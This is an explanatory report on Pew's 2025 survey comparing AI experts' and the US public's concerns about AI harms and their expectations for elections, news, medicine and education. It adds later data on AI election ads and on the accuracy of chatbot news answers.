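# How AI Experts and the US Public Rated Specific AI Risks in Pew's 2025 Report

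## How Pew asked AI experts and the public the same questions

In 2024 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked a sample of US adults and a group of AI experts the same questions about AI. The two groups gave similar answers on false information, bias, elections and news, but very different ones on human connection, medical care and education. For example, 55% of each group were highly worried about bias, while 84% of the experts and 44% of the public expected AI to do good in medical care.

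*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) also reported a wider split over AI's effect on the country as a whole. 56% of the experts expected that effect to be positive over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts are more hopeful in general, yet they worry about some particular harms as much as the public does. A single question about AI as a whole doesn't show this, which is a good reason to consider each harm separately.

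Pew released the report on April 3, 2025. Its authors are Colleen McClain, Brian Kennedy, Jeffrey Gottfried, Monica Anderson and Giancarlo Pasquini, who was then a research associate at Pew. The percentages are tallies of respondents' answers, not the authors' opinions about AI. Three outside advisers, from the Aspen Institute, the Brookings Institution and the research institute SRI International, commented on the sample design, the questionnaire and a draft.

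### The public sample

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults between August 12 and 18, 2024. All of them belong to its American Trends Panel, a group of people who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. Pew recruits members by writing to households picked at random from the Postal Service's address file and inviting the adult in each household who has the next birthday, so nearly every adult in the country has some chance of selection. 5,195 people answered online and 215 by telephone, in English or Spanish.

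Pew then weighted the answers, counting some respondents for a little more than one person and others for a little less, so that the sample matched the adult population on age, gender, education, race, party, religion, internet use and several other traits. The margin of sampling error is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, meaning that if Pew drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 1.6 points of the one it would get by asking every adult.

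Of the 5,961 panel members Pew invited to take the public survey, 91% answered, but far more people had dropped out earlier. About 11% of households responded to the recruitment surveys, 73% of the people Pew then invited to the panel agreed to join, and 40% of those were still active in August 2024. Together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%, lower than any response rate in the expert survey. Pew can identify which kinds of people are missing from the public sample and correct for them because the Census Bureau and other sources publish data on the makeup of the adult population, but no one publishes comparable data on AI experts.

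These answers are now two years old. The public's general mood has hardly changed since then. In August 2024, 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 52% were in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Use has changed much more. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% who had ever tried one in 2024, though Pew changed the wording in between. But they surveyed only the public, and their published results don't repeat the 2024 lists of harms and areas of life.

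### Finding the AI experts

Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that no master list of AI experts exists from which a pollster could draw at random. Pew had to build one, and its definition of an expert follows from how it did so. An AI expert, in this survey, is someone living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who was an author or presenter at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. McClain and colleagues describe the procedure in some detail:

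1. Pew chose the conferences with its advisers. They include large research meetings such as NeurIPS and AAAI, meetings on fairness and ethics such as FAccT and AIES, and business events such as the AI Summit New York.
2. Researchers took the name of every author in the published proceedings, or of every speaker where a conference had no proceedings. They removed people who lived abroad, checking LinkedIn and personal websites in doubtful cases. That left 8,377 people.
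3. They found email addresses for 7,933 of them.
4. A trial mailing to 600 people on August 14 and 15, 2024 produced very few completed surveys. Pew paused until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation, and on September 20 offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people to see if it helped. Pew adopted the gift card and began the full survey on October 3, with three reminders to follow.
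5. By October 31, 1,013 people had confirmed that they qualified and had completed the survey. Another 29 did not qualify, 41 refused or broke off, and 6,850 never logged on.

Pew calculated a response rate of 12%, leaving out the 29 people who did not qualify but including the 444 for whom it had no address. Since the August mailing drew so few responses, most of the expert answers must date from late September and October, a month or two after the public's. Both surveys closed before the November 2024 presidential election, which matters for the answers about elections.

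Pew wrote to everyone it could reach and did not set a quota for each conference, so a research meeting with long proceedings supplied more names than a business event with a short list of speakers.

### Who replied, and how far their answers reach

Of the 1,013 experts, 74% were men and 21% women. Two-thirds (66%) worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Current students made up 40%, and the same share were under 30. Half of the sample was Asian and about a third White. Only 2% were Black and 5% Hispanic, roughly 20 and 50 people, too few for Pew to report their answers separately. Yam attributed the sample's youth partly to the method, because graduate students often write and present conference papers. The group was well informed, since 72% had spent between 5 and 20 years working on or studying AI or related topics, but it was not a panel of laboratory heads and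 did not represent the industry as a whole.

Pew reported the expert answers without weighting them, because weighting requires a known population to match. The results therefore represent only the experts who replied.

Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. If equal numbers of men and women had replied, with the same views, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. The make-up of the group could plausibly shift an expert figure by several points, which is too little to explain a gap of 40 points but enough to create or erase a gap of five.

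Pew reports a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 points for the experts, which matches the formula for a simple random sample, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,013) ≈ 0.031. That formula covers only the error that comes from random sampling, but Pew invited every expert it could, and the experts chose whether to answer the email. Suppose that 60% of those who replied held some view, but only 50% of those who did not reply. With 12% replying, the true share for the whole list would be about 51%, so the survey would be off by nine points while the reported margin was still 3.1. A list four times as long, with the same pattern of replies, would halve the margin but not reduce the nine-point error.

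Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts over Zoom between October 18 and November 26, 2024, for about half an hour each. It chose a varied group of 15 men, 14 women and one person who described their gender in some other way, with seven or eight each of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts. The interviews can show how an expert reasons about bias or regulation, and they include people from groups with too few survey respondents to report on, but they don't measure how common a view is. All 30 had already answered the survey, so the interviews don't cover the views of people who didn't respond to it.

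### Two kinds of question

The comparisons of single harms and areas of life rest on two questions, which Pew worded identically for both groups.

| | Concern question | Impact question |
|---|---|---|
| Core wording | "how concerned are you about..." | "what impact do you think artificial intelligence (AI) will have on..." |
| Subjects | Seven possible harms | Ten areas of US life |
| Period | None stated | The next 20 years |
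| Answers | Extremely, very, somewhat, not too or not at all concerned | Very or somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat or very negative |
| "Not sure" option | No | Yes |
| Who answered | All respondents | A random half for each area |

The seven harms in the concern question are bias in AI's decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, people not understanding what AI can do, less connection between people, and job loss. Pew calls people "highly concerned" if they answered "extremely" or "very" concerned.

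For the impact question, Pew randomly split each group in half and asked each half about five areas. One half (2,701 adults and 529 experts) rated medical care, K-12 education, elections, the economy and criminal justice. The other half (2,709 adults and 484 experts) rated news, the arts, personal relationships, jobs and the environment. The smaller samples widen the margins of error, to a little over 4 points for the experts by the formula above. Nobody rated both elections and news, so we cannot tell from the data whether the same people are pessimistic about both.

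The concern question measures how much people worry about a harm, while the impact question measures what effect they expect AI to have. Someone may be very concerned about a harm they think unlikely because it would be terrible if it happened. Someone may also worry a great deal about wrong answers from a medical chatbot and still expect AI to improve medicine on balance, but the concern question has no positive answers for recording that expectation. Elections and news appear only in the impact question, while false information and impersonation appear only in the concern question. Comparing percentages across the two questions therefore can't show that people fear, say, impersonation more than damage to elections.

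The concern question also had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to pick a level of concern or skip the item, and almost nobody skipped. The impact question did have one, and between 13% and 30% of the public chose it, depending on the area, compared with 1% to 16% of the experts. A low share of positive answers from the public on that question is therefore partly due to indecision.

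The same words can mean different things to the two groups. Pew gave the public a one-sentence definition of AI as something that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. The expert topline, Pew's published table of every answer, contains no such definition. Pew Research Center cautions in its *Methodology* (2025) that question wording can introduce error on top of sampling error.

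### Harms missing from the list

People could already encounter most of the seven harms in 2024. Pew did not ask how concerned people were about humans losing control of AI, AI in weapons, or cyberattacks. The survey therefore cannot show whether experts and the public agree on those risks, and a ranking of the seven does not cover everything people fear from AI.

A later Pew survey, which Yam discussed with 80,000 Hours, suggests that the public may have expressed concern about loss of control if asked. In that survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. About 17% of that group mentioned loss of control, compared with 18% who mentioned inaccurate information and 9% who mentioned job loss. Pew has no matching answers from experts.

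The nearest item in the 2024 survey was a separate question on how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. McClain and colleagues found that 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought this extremely or very likely, while 18% of the public and 46% of the experts thought it unlikely. Another 30% of the experts called major harm "somewhat likely", so half of them thought it at least somewhat likely, as did 67% of the public.

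Pew did not define "major harm". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Yam, guessed that experts think of catastrophes such as an AI escaping human control, while the public also counts lost jobs and weaker personal ties. Yam thought Wiblin might be right. If so, the 15-point gap could come from the two groups interpreting the term differently, and the experts' 20% would be more alarming than the public's figure because it would count only catastrophes.

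## Five harms compared: false information, impersonation, data misuse, bias and lost connection

The most common worry was false information among the AI experts and impersonation among the public. The two groups differed most on job loss and on AI leaving people less connected to each other. The table, based on the toplines that McClain and colleagues published, gives the share of each group who were highly concerned about each of the seven harms and the share who chose the strongest answer, "extremely concerned".

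| Possible harm | Public, highly concerned | Experts, highly concerned | Public, extremely concerned | Experts, extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | ~78% | ~65% | 49% | 30% |
| AI misusing personal information | ~70% | ~59% | 40% | 27% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | 34% | 35% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | ~58% | ~52% | 29% | 25% |
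| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | 30% | 14% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | 28% | 7% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | 29% | 23% |

A tilde (~) marks a sum of two rounded shares, which can be a point off the exact figure.

On average across the listed risks, about 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned. Much of that difference comes from job loss and lost connection. Without those two risks, the averages are 65% for the public and 60% for the experts.

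The experts also distinguished more sharply between harms, with figures ranging from 25% to 70%, compared with 55% to 78% for the public. The public's four lowest figures are within three points of each other, so their order means little.

Job loss produced the widest gap between AI experts and the public. The share of US adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs grew from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). A little over half of each group worried about people not understanding what AI can do.

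### False information

False information is the only one of the five harms that worried more experts than members of the public, 70% against 66%. That difference is too small to rely on, because sampling error alone could account for about 3.5 points, and the experts who answered may not be typical of those who didn't. It is safer to conclude that the two groups were about equally worried. Even that is surprising, because only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

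Pew's wording, "people getting inaccurate information from AI", could cover both chatbots giving wrong answers and people using AI to produce falsehoods on purpose. One expert whom Pew interviewed had the second problem in mind, saying that misinformation has always been an issue with technology but that people can now produce it "at a way larger scale". The survey doesn't show how many experts were thinking of each problem.

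In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked adults who don't use chatbots why they don't. Distrust of the information was a major reason for 45%, while 60% said they weren't interested.

### Impersonation

About 78% of the public and 65% of the experts were highly concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. The gap is wider for extreme concern, which 49% of the public and 30% of the experts reported. More of the public was extremely concerned about impersonation than about any other harm, and only 6% of the public had little or no concern about it.

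Pew didn't ask people why they felt this way, but a man in his 40s gave one reason in a later survey. He wrote that AI can easily fake a person's likeness and voice, so criminals could steal identities or make innocent people appear to say things they never said.

Many people also doubt that they would notice a fake. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on that later survey, which Pew conducted in June 2025. In it, 76% of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, and 53% had little or no confidence. These answers measure people's confidence, which may differ from their actual ability. The question also didn't mention phone calls, where a faked voice may be harder to check.

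### Misuse of personal data

About 70% of the public and 60% of the experts were highly concerned about AI misusing personal information. "Misuse" could mean that criminals steal the data or that an organization collects it without giving people a real choice. One expert raised the second problem with Pew when discussing facial recognition at airports. The expert wanted to know where the data goes, how the airport stores it, and whether a traveler could refuse to have a picture taken and still make the flight.

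The experts were less worried than the public about data misuse, but a similar share wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives (57% of experts and 55% of the public). More of the experts were comfortable with the control they had (38%, compared with 19% of the public), and 26% of the public weren't sure.

Gottfried and colleagues reported that by February 2026, 71% of adults thought increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3% thought it would make it more secure. The 71% is close to the share who were highly concerned in 2024, but the two figures don't show a trend because the newer question was about what people expected, not how worried they were.

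### Bias

Experts and the public had similar levels of concern about bias. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned, 30% were somewhat concerned and 14% had little or no concern. But more of the public was extremely concerned, at 29% compared with 23% of the experts.

Bias nonetheless ranked differently in the two groups. It was fourth of seven among the experts' concerns, slightly above their average for the list. Among the public's it was last, eight points below the average, though only just behind the three harms above it. An organization that addressed the public's concerns in order would therefore leave bias until last, even though the public was as likely as the experts to be highly concerned about it.

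Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take into account the experiences and views of six groups. In the next table, "well" combines "very well" and "somewhat well", and "not well" combines "not too well" and "not at all well".

| Whose views | Experts: well | Experts: not well | Experts: not sure | Public: well | Public: not well | Public: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 8% | 15% | 42% | 21% | 37% |
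| White adults | 73% | 7% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 28% | 19% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Women | 44% | 38% | 17% | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Black adults | 27% | 52% | 20% | 19% | 38% | 42% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 52% | 21% | 17% | 39% | 44% |

The experts saw more inequality than the public did in how well AI designers take different racial groups' views into account. Among people who gave an opinion, about a third of both experts and the public thought designers do this well for Black adults, while about 91% of the experts and 67% of the public thought so for White adults. The experts also saw more inequality between men and women. When unsure respondents are included, a larger share of experts than of the public answered "well" for every group, but about four in ten members of the public were unsure.

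Women were less likely than men to think AI designers took women's views into account well. Among experts, 27% of women and 50% of men thought so. Among the public, 22% of women and 33% of men did.

The public's opinion of designers has also fallen. Between November 2021 and August 2024, the share answering "well" dropped by six to nine points for each of the six groups, including men and White adults, while the share who were unsure hardly changed. This looks more like a general loss of trust in designers than a growing belief that they favor some groups over others.

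Two experts described different causes of bias to Pew. One had asked an AI system for a picture of a Black family at a table, and everyone in the pictures it produced was biracial. This expert thought that people who don't know what a Black family looks like will pass their mistakes on to the model. The other, who was White, considered the bias "completely unintentional" and blamed the training data, which developers collect from the internet and mostly comes from wealthy Western countries.

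If the first expert is right, hiring a wider range of designers should reduce bias, but if the second is right, the same designers could remove much of it by choosing better data. Both could be partly right, since designers choose the data. Pew's question about designers covers only one possible source of bias, and it doesn't measure how often AI makes biased decisions.

### Lost connection

Among the public, 57% were highly concerned about AI leading to less connection between people, compared with 37% of the experts. The 20-point gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. Little or no concern was more common among the experts, at 31%, than among the public, at 14%.

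More experts expect AI to damage personal relationships than are very worried about it. In the half-sample asked about AI's effect on relationships over the next 20 years, 43% of the experts expected it to be negative, almost as many as the 47% of the public who did. A positive effect was expected by 21% of the experts and 8% of the public.

One reason may be that the experts expect milder damage, since 9% of them chose "very negative", compared with 19% of the public. The two groups also look more alike than they are because 24% of the public and 9% of the experts were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 62% of the public and 47% of the experts expected a negative effect.

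The public was still pessimistic a year later. Kennedy and colleagues found that in June 2025, 50% of adults thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 5% thought it would make them better. Among adults under 30, 58% expected people to get worse at this, compared with 40% of those aged 65 and over.

When people in the same survey who rated AI's risks as high explained why in their own words, the largest group, 27%, mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections. That is a reason not to read too much into lost connection coming only fifth on the public's list. But Pew's category also includes people becoming lazier or less able to think critically, so the 27% doesn't show how many were worried about relationships in particular.

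### Differences between men and women

Among the experts, women were far more worried than men about data misuse, bias and false information, according to McClain and colleagues. The gap was smaller on lost connection, with 45% of women and 35% of men highly concerned. Male and female experts had similar views on impersonation and job loss. Among the public, most of these gender differences were minimal, but 63% of women and 52% of men were highly concerned about lost connection.

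Because most of the experts were men, these gaps affect the comparison. With equal numbers of men and women, a ten-point gap between them would raise the overall expert figure by about three points, and a 20-point gap would raise it by nearly six. The effect differs from harm to harm:

- On bias, the exact match would probably disappear, and the experts would be the more worried group.
- On data misuse, the public's lead of about 11 points would shrink.
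- On impersonation, the public's lead would hardly change.
- On lost connection, the expert figure would rise to about 40%, still 17 points below the public's. Even the women among the experts were less worried about this than men in the public.

The experts' lower concern about impersonation and lost connection therefore doesn't depend on the sample being mostly men.

### Changes since 2024

Pew has not published a repeat of the seven-item question, so we can't tell whether concern about each harm has risen or fallen. The February 2026 topline from Gottfried and colleagues and the June 2026 topline from Pew Research Center both note that Pew held some questions back, so it may have asked this one again but not yet published the answers. Neither survey included experts, so neither could update the experts' 2024 answers.

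But Pew has asked about overall concern every year. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but that can't explain the jump, which came after the wording changed.

The total has held steady, but opinion has changed considerably within age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. If worry about particular harms has changed in the same way, the table at the start of this section could still be about right for the public as a whole but badly out of date for young adults.

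*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared Pew's result with four other surveys that used random samples, and all four also found that Americans are more negative than positive about AI. In one of them, by Quinnipiac University in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. Quinnipiac also asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a danger missing from Pew's list. In September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned about this and another 35% were somewhat concerned.

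## Expected effects on elections and news

Both groups gave their most negative forecasts for elections and news, out of the ten areas in the impact question. At least half of each group expected AI to harm each of these two areas over the next 20 years, and few expected it to do good. The table gives every answer, from the toplines that McClain and colleagues published.

| Expected effect | Elections: public | Elections: experts | News: public | News: experts |
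|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 2% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Somewhat positive | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Equally positive and negative | 17% | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 33% | 26% | 36% |
| Very negative | 30% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| Not sure | 23% | 9% | 16% | 4% |
| No answer | <1% | 1% | <1% | 0% |

Each area went to a half-sample, which included 529 experts for elections and 484 for news. On elections, 9% of the public and 11% of the experts expected a positive effect, while 50% and 61% expected a negative one. On news, 10% of the public and 18% of the experts were positive, and 51% and 56% were negative. (The public's 51% is a point above the sum of the rounded shares in the table.)

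A larger share of experts than of the public expected AI to harm elections. But among those who expected a negative effect, about 60% of the public and 46% of the experts chose "very negative".

The experts were more hopeful than the public about AI in general, so their pessimism about elections and news is more striking. But they qualified for the survey through their work on AI, and many may know more about what AI can produce than about how voters decide or how newsrooms pay for reporting.

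### Leaving out the people who were unsure

The experts look more pessimistic than the public in both areas, by 11 points on elections and five on news. But fewer of them were unsure, which leaves more of them to give every other answer, including the negative ones. To compare only people who gave a view, we can divide the share expecting harm by the share who gave any answer other than "not sure":

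| | Expected harm | Unsure or no answer | Calculation | Harm, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, public | 50% | 23% | 50 ÷ 77 | 65% |
| Elections, experts | 61% | 10% | 61 ÷ 90 | 68% |
| News, public | 51% | 16% | 51 ÷ 84 | 61% |
| News, experts | 56% | 4% | 56 ÷ 96 | 58% |

The gap on elections shrinks from 11 points to three, and the public becomes slightly more pessimistic than the experts about news. Both remaining gaps are smaller than the margin of error for a half-sample of experts.

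These results represent everyone in each group only if the unsure people would have divided like the rest had Pew pressed them for an answer. They might not have, because people who are unsure about AI and elections may follow both subjects less closely and might have settled on "equally positive and negative". If only a third of the unsure members of the public had expected harm, the public's figure for elections would be about 58%, and the experts would still be about ten points more pessimistic. The size of the gap on elections therefore depends on answers the survey didn't collect. The assumption matters less for news, because fewer people were unsure.

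### Journalists' jobs and AI-written news

The two groups gave nearly the same answer about journalists' jobs, with 59% of the public and 60% of the experts expecting AI to reduce them over the next 20 years. Only 5% of the public and 6% of the experts expected more jobs. Excluding those who were unsure (19% of the public and 6% of the experts), 73% of the public and 64% of the experts expected fewer jobs. In the half-sample of experts, 29% thought AI would make little difference, compared with 17% of the public.

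Pew also asked both groups whether AI, as it was in 2024, would write a news story better or worse than people who do it for a living. Among the public, 19% said better and 41% said worse, compared with 33% and 47% of the experts. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of each group thought AI would do worse. Respondents were judging systems that are now more than two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

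Most people expected fewer journalists, though few thought AI was a better writer. These answers can be consistent because the question about jobs covered the next 20 years, and a publisher might also replace a reporter with AI that writes worse but costs much less.

### What happened in the 2024 election

A 20-year forecast made in 2024 runs until 2044, so nobody can score it after two years. Pew also did not define a "negative" effect, which could mean anything from more fake videos to a stolen election. The evidence so far can still show which harms have begun and roughly how common they are.

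Both surveys closed before the November 2024 election. Afterward, the fact-checking organization PolitiFact reviewed its coverage of election misinformation. Some of the images and videos it had checked involved AI, but many of the viral ones were "cheap fakes", meaning real material edited deceptively without AI.

Donald Trump's repeated claim that noncitizens were voting was one of the campaign's most successful falsehoods, and it didn't require faked images. Noncitizen voting is extremely rare, but by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about it. PolitiFact thought Trump's claims had worked, though the polling doesn't prove that they caused the concern.

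AI also gave politicians a new way to dismiss real footage. Trump falsely claimed that a video montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and made a similar claim about a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. Better detection of fakes would only partly solve this problem, since politicians can call a real video fake even when no fakes are circulating.

PolitiFact's account suggests that AI added to misinformation in 2024 but was not its main source. However, fact-checkers mostly see what spreads widely in public, so they would miss a deceptive message that a campaign sent privately to a few thousand voters.

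### What happened in the 2026 midterms

By the November 2026 midterms, campaigns were using AI much more. This is best documented in advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group at Wesleyan University that tracks political ads, looked for ads generated or enhanced with AI by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in the ads it was already tracking. In its first count, in May, the project found 33. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million by mid-October.

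In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reported a final figure after the vote from the journalism institute Poynter. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, and groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads.

The increase is real, but the multiple is misleading because it implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. Trackers may also have missed more AI ads in 2024, when fewer people were looking for them. A comparison with all political advertising is more informative. Total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). If the two totals cover the same kinds of ads, the AI ads that trackers found made up less than 3% of spending. The true share is higher, since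 the project says it undercounts AI ads. Its method would probably miss an ad with a chatbot-written script and ordinary footage.

An AI ad does not necessarily deceive anyone. The count includes deepfakes, which show a person doing or saying something they never did, but also ads that merely use AI visuals. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), so voters often had to work out for themselves which kind they were watching. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blamed the lack of disclaimers on a patchwork of state laws.

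Campaigns may also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults how they would react if they learned afterward that AI had been involved in things such as a political speech or a news article. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, found that reactions leaned negative in all seven scenarios, though many people said their views would not change.

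Chatbots were the other new element in 2026. Some campaigns used them to talk with voters, and *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warned that a chatbot could give false information or make promises that the candidate doesn't endorse. Voters also consulted general-purpose chatbots. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the election, reported that these chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

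The Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on voting rights, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed well-known falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. But most of them could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

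On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give a false story more credibility than any social media post. That is plausible, but a single case can't show how often this happens or how many voters believed the chatbots' answers.

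All of this is evidence that people used AI in the campaign, and some of it is evidence that AI misled them or could have, but none of it measures how many votes changed. According to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), researchers who met in Washington days before the midterms were still debating how effective the technology is. They also discussed how AI could make running elections more efficient and accessible, though officials lack the resources and expertise to use it well. The 11% of experts who expected a positive effect may have had such benefits in mind.

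### Who gets news from AI

AI can change how people get news and how journalists and others produce it. In August 2025, 2% of 5,153 US adults surveyed got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other news sources.

Few adults turned first to AI chatbots for breaking news, too. In Pew results reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% named their preferred news organization as their first source, 28% a search engine, 19% social media and 1% an AI chatbot. But search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their links, so some of the 28% were probably reading AI output without thinking of it as a chatbot. Chatbot use has also grown since then, so these figures for chatbot use may already be too low.

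According to Pew Research Center, only 24% of people who did get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate. These answers depend on what readers notice, and a reader with no other source for a story will miss many errors and may suspect some that aren't there.

### How accurate AI assistants are about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a more direct test, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant had separated opinion from fact.

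A study of AI assistants found at least one significant problem in 45% of their answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. It reported that 31% of answers had serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major errors of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that 81% of the answers had some problem when minor faults were included.

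Gemini accounts for much of the total. Its answers had significant problems 76% of the time, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The results were also improving. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. The comparable part of the later study found them in 37%. The journalists worked on the later study in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the BBC and EBU. All of these assistants have changed since, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to how often they are wrong now.

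The study may make AI look worse than it is, for two reasons. The judges worked for broadcasters, which compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity when it released the results. The study also judged only AI answers, and without a comparable error rate for newspapers and broadcasters, we can't tell how much accuracy a reader loses by switching to an assistant.

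### False stories in real outlets

AI can also damage the news before a chatbot relays it to readers. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published them. Even people who avoided chatbots and read only a local paper could have seen one.

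## Expected effects on medical care and education

Both groups were most hopeful about medical care, where 84% of the experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years. For K-12 education, the figures were 61% and 24%. The table gives the full results from McClain and colleagues.

| Expected effect | Medical care: public | Medical care: experts | K-12 education: public | K-12 education: experts |
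|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 16% | 46% | 6% | 26% |
| Somewhat positive | 28% | 38% | 18% | 36% |
| Equally positive and negative | 21% | 9% | 23% | 15% |
| Somewhat negative | 10% | 3% | 18% | 13% |
| Very negative | 9% | 1% | 16% | 7% |
| Not sure | 17% | 2% | 19% | 3% |
| No answer | <1% | 1% | <1% | 1% |

On medical care, 19% of the public and 4% of the experts expected a negative effect. On education, 34% and 20% did. (The experts' 61% for education is a point below the sum of the rounded shares.)

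Of the ten areas, medical care had the third-largest gap between experts and the public, after how people do their jobs (73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect) and the economy (69% and 21%). It was the only area where more of the public expected a positive effect than a negative one.

### Diagnosis and doctors' jobs

Pew asked all respondents whether AI, as it was in 2024, would do better or worse at making a medical diagnosis than people whose job it is. Among the public, 26% said better and 33% said worse, while 41% of the experts said better and 31% said worse. Excluding the 26% of the public and 9% of the experts who were unsure, 35% of the public and 45% of the experts thought AI would do better. The public rated AI higher on diagnosis than on any of the other seven tasks in the question, which included driving, hiring and writing songs.

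The two groups therefore disagreed much less about what AI could already do in 2024 than about what it would do for medicine by 2044. Fewer than half of the experts thought AI already diagnosed better than doctors, so many of the 84% must have expected further progress or benefits other than more accurate diagnosis. One expert told Pew that AI could speed up drug development and reduce both missed cases and false alarms in breast cancer. AI that only matched a doctor could also help if it were easier to reach. In a later Pew survey, which Eileen Yam discussed with 80,000 Hours, one member of the public hoped for faster diagnosis in rural areas, where patients depend on what their own doctor knows.

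Among AI experts, 18% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for doctors in 20 years, and 63% expected it to make little difference. Among the public, 28% expected fewer jobs and 44% expected little difference.

### Health care in 2026

Pew surveyed 3,488 members of the American Trends Panel on the subject again in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reported that 37% expected the use of AI for things like diagnosis and treatment to lead to better health for patients, 36% expected worse health, and 26% expected little difference.

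Sixty percent of adults would be uncomfortable with their doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable. Only 36% expected AI to worsen patients' health outcomes, so at least 24% were uncomfortable without expecting worse outcomes.

They may have had other reasons. According to the web edition of the same report, 47% thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and 10% thought it would improve it. About half also expected patients' health information to become less secure, while about three in ten thought AI could make health care easier to get.

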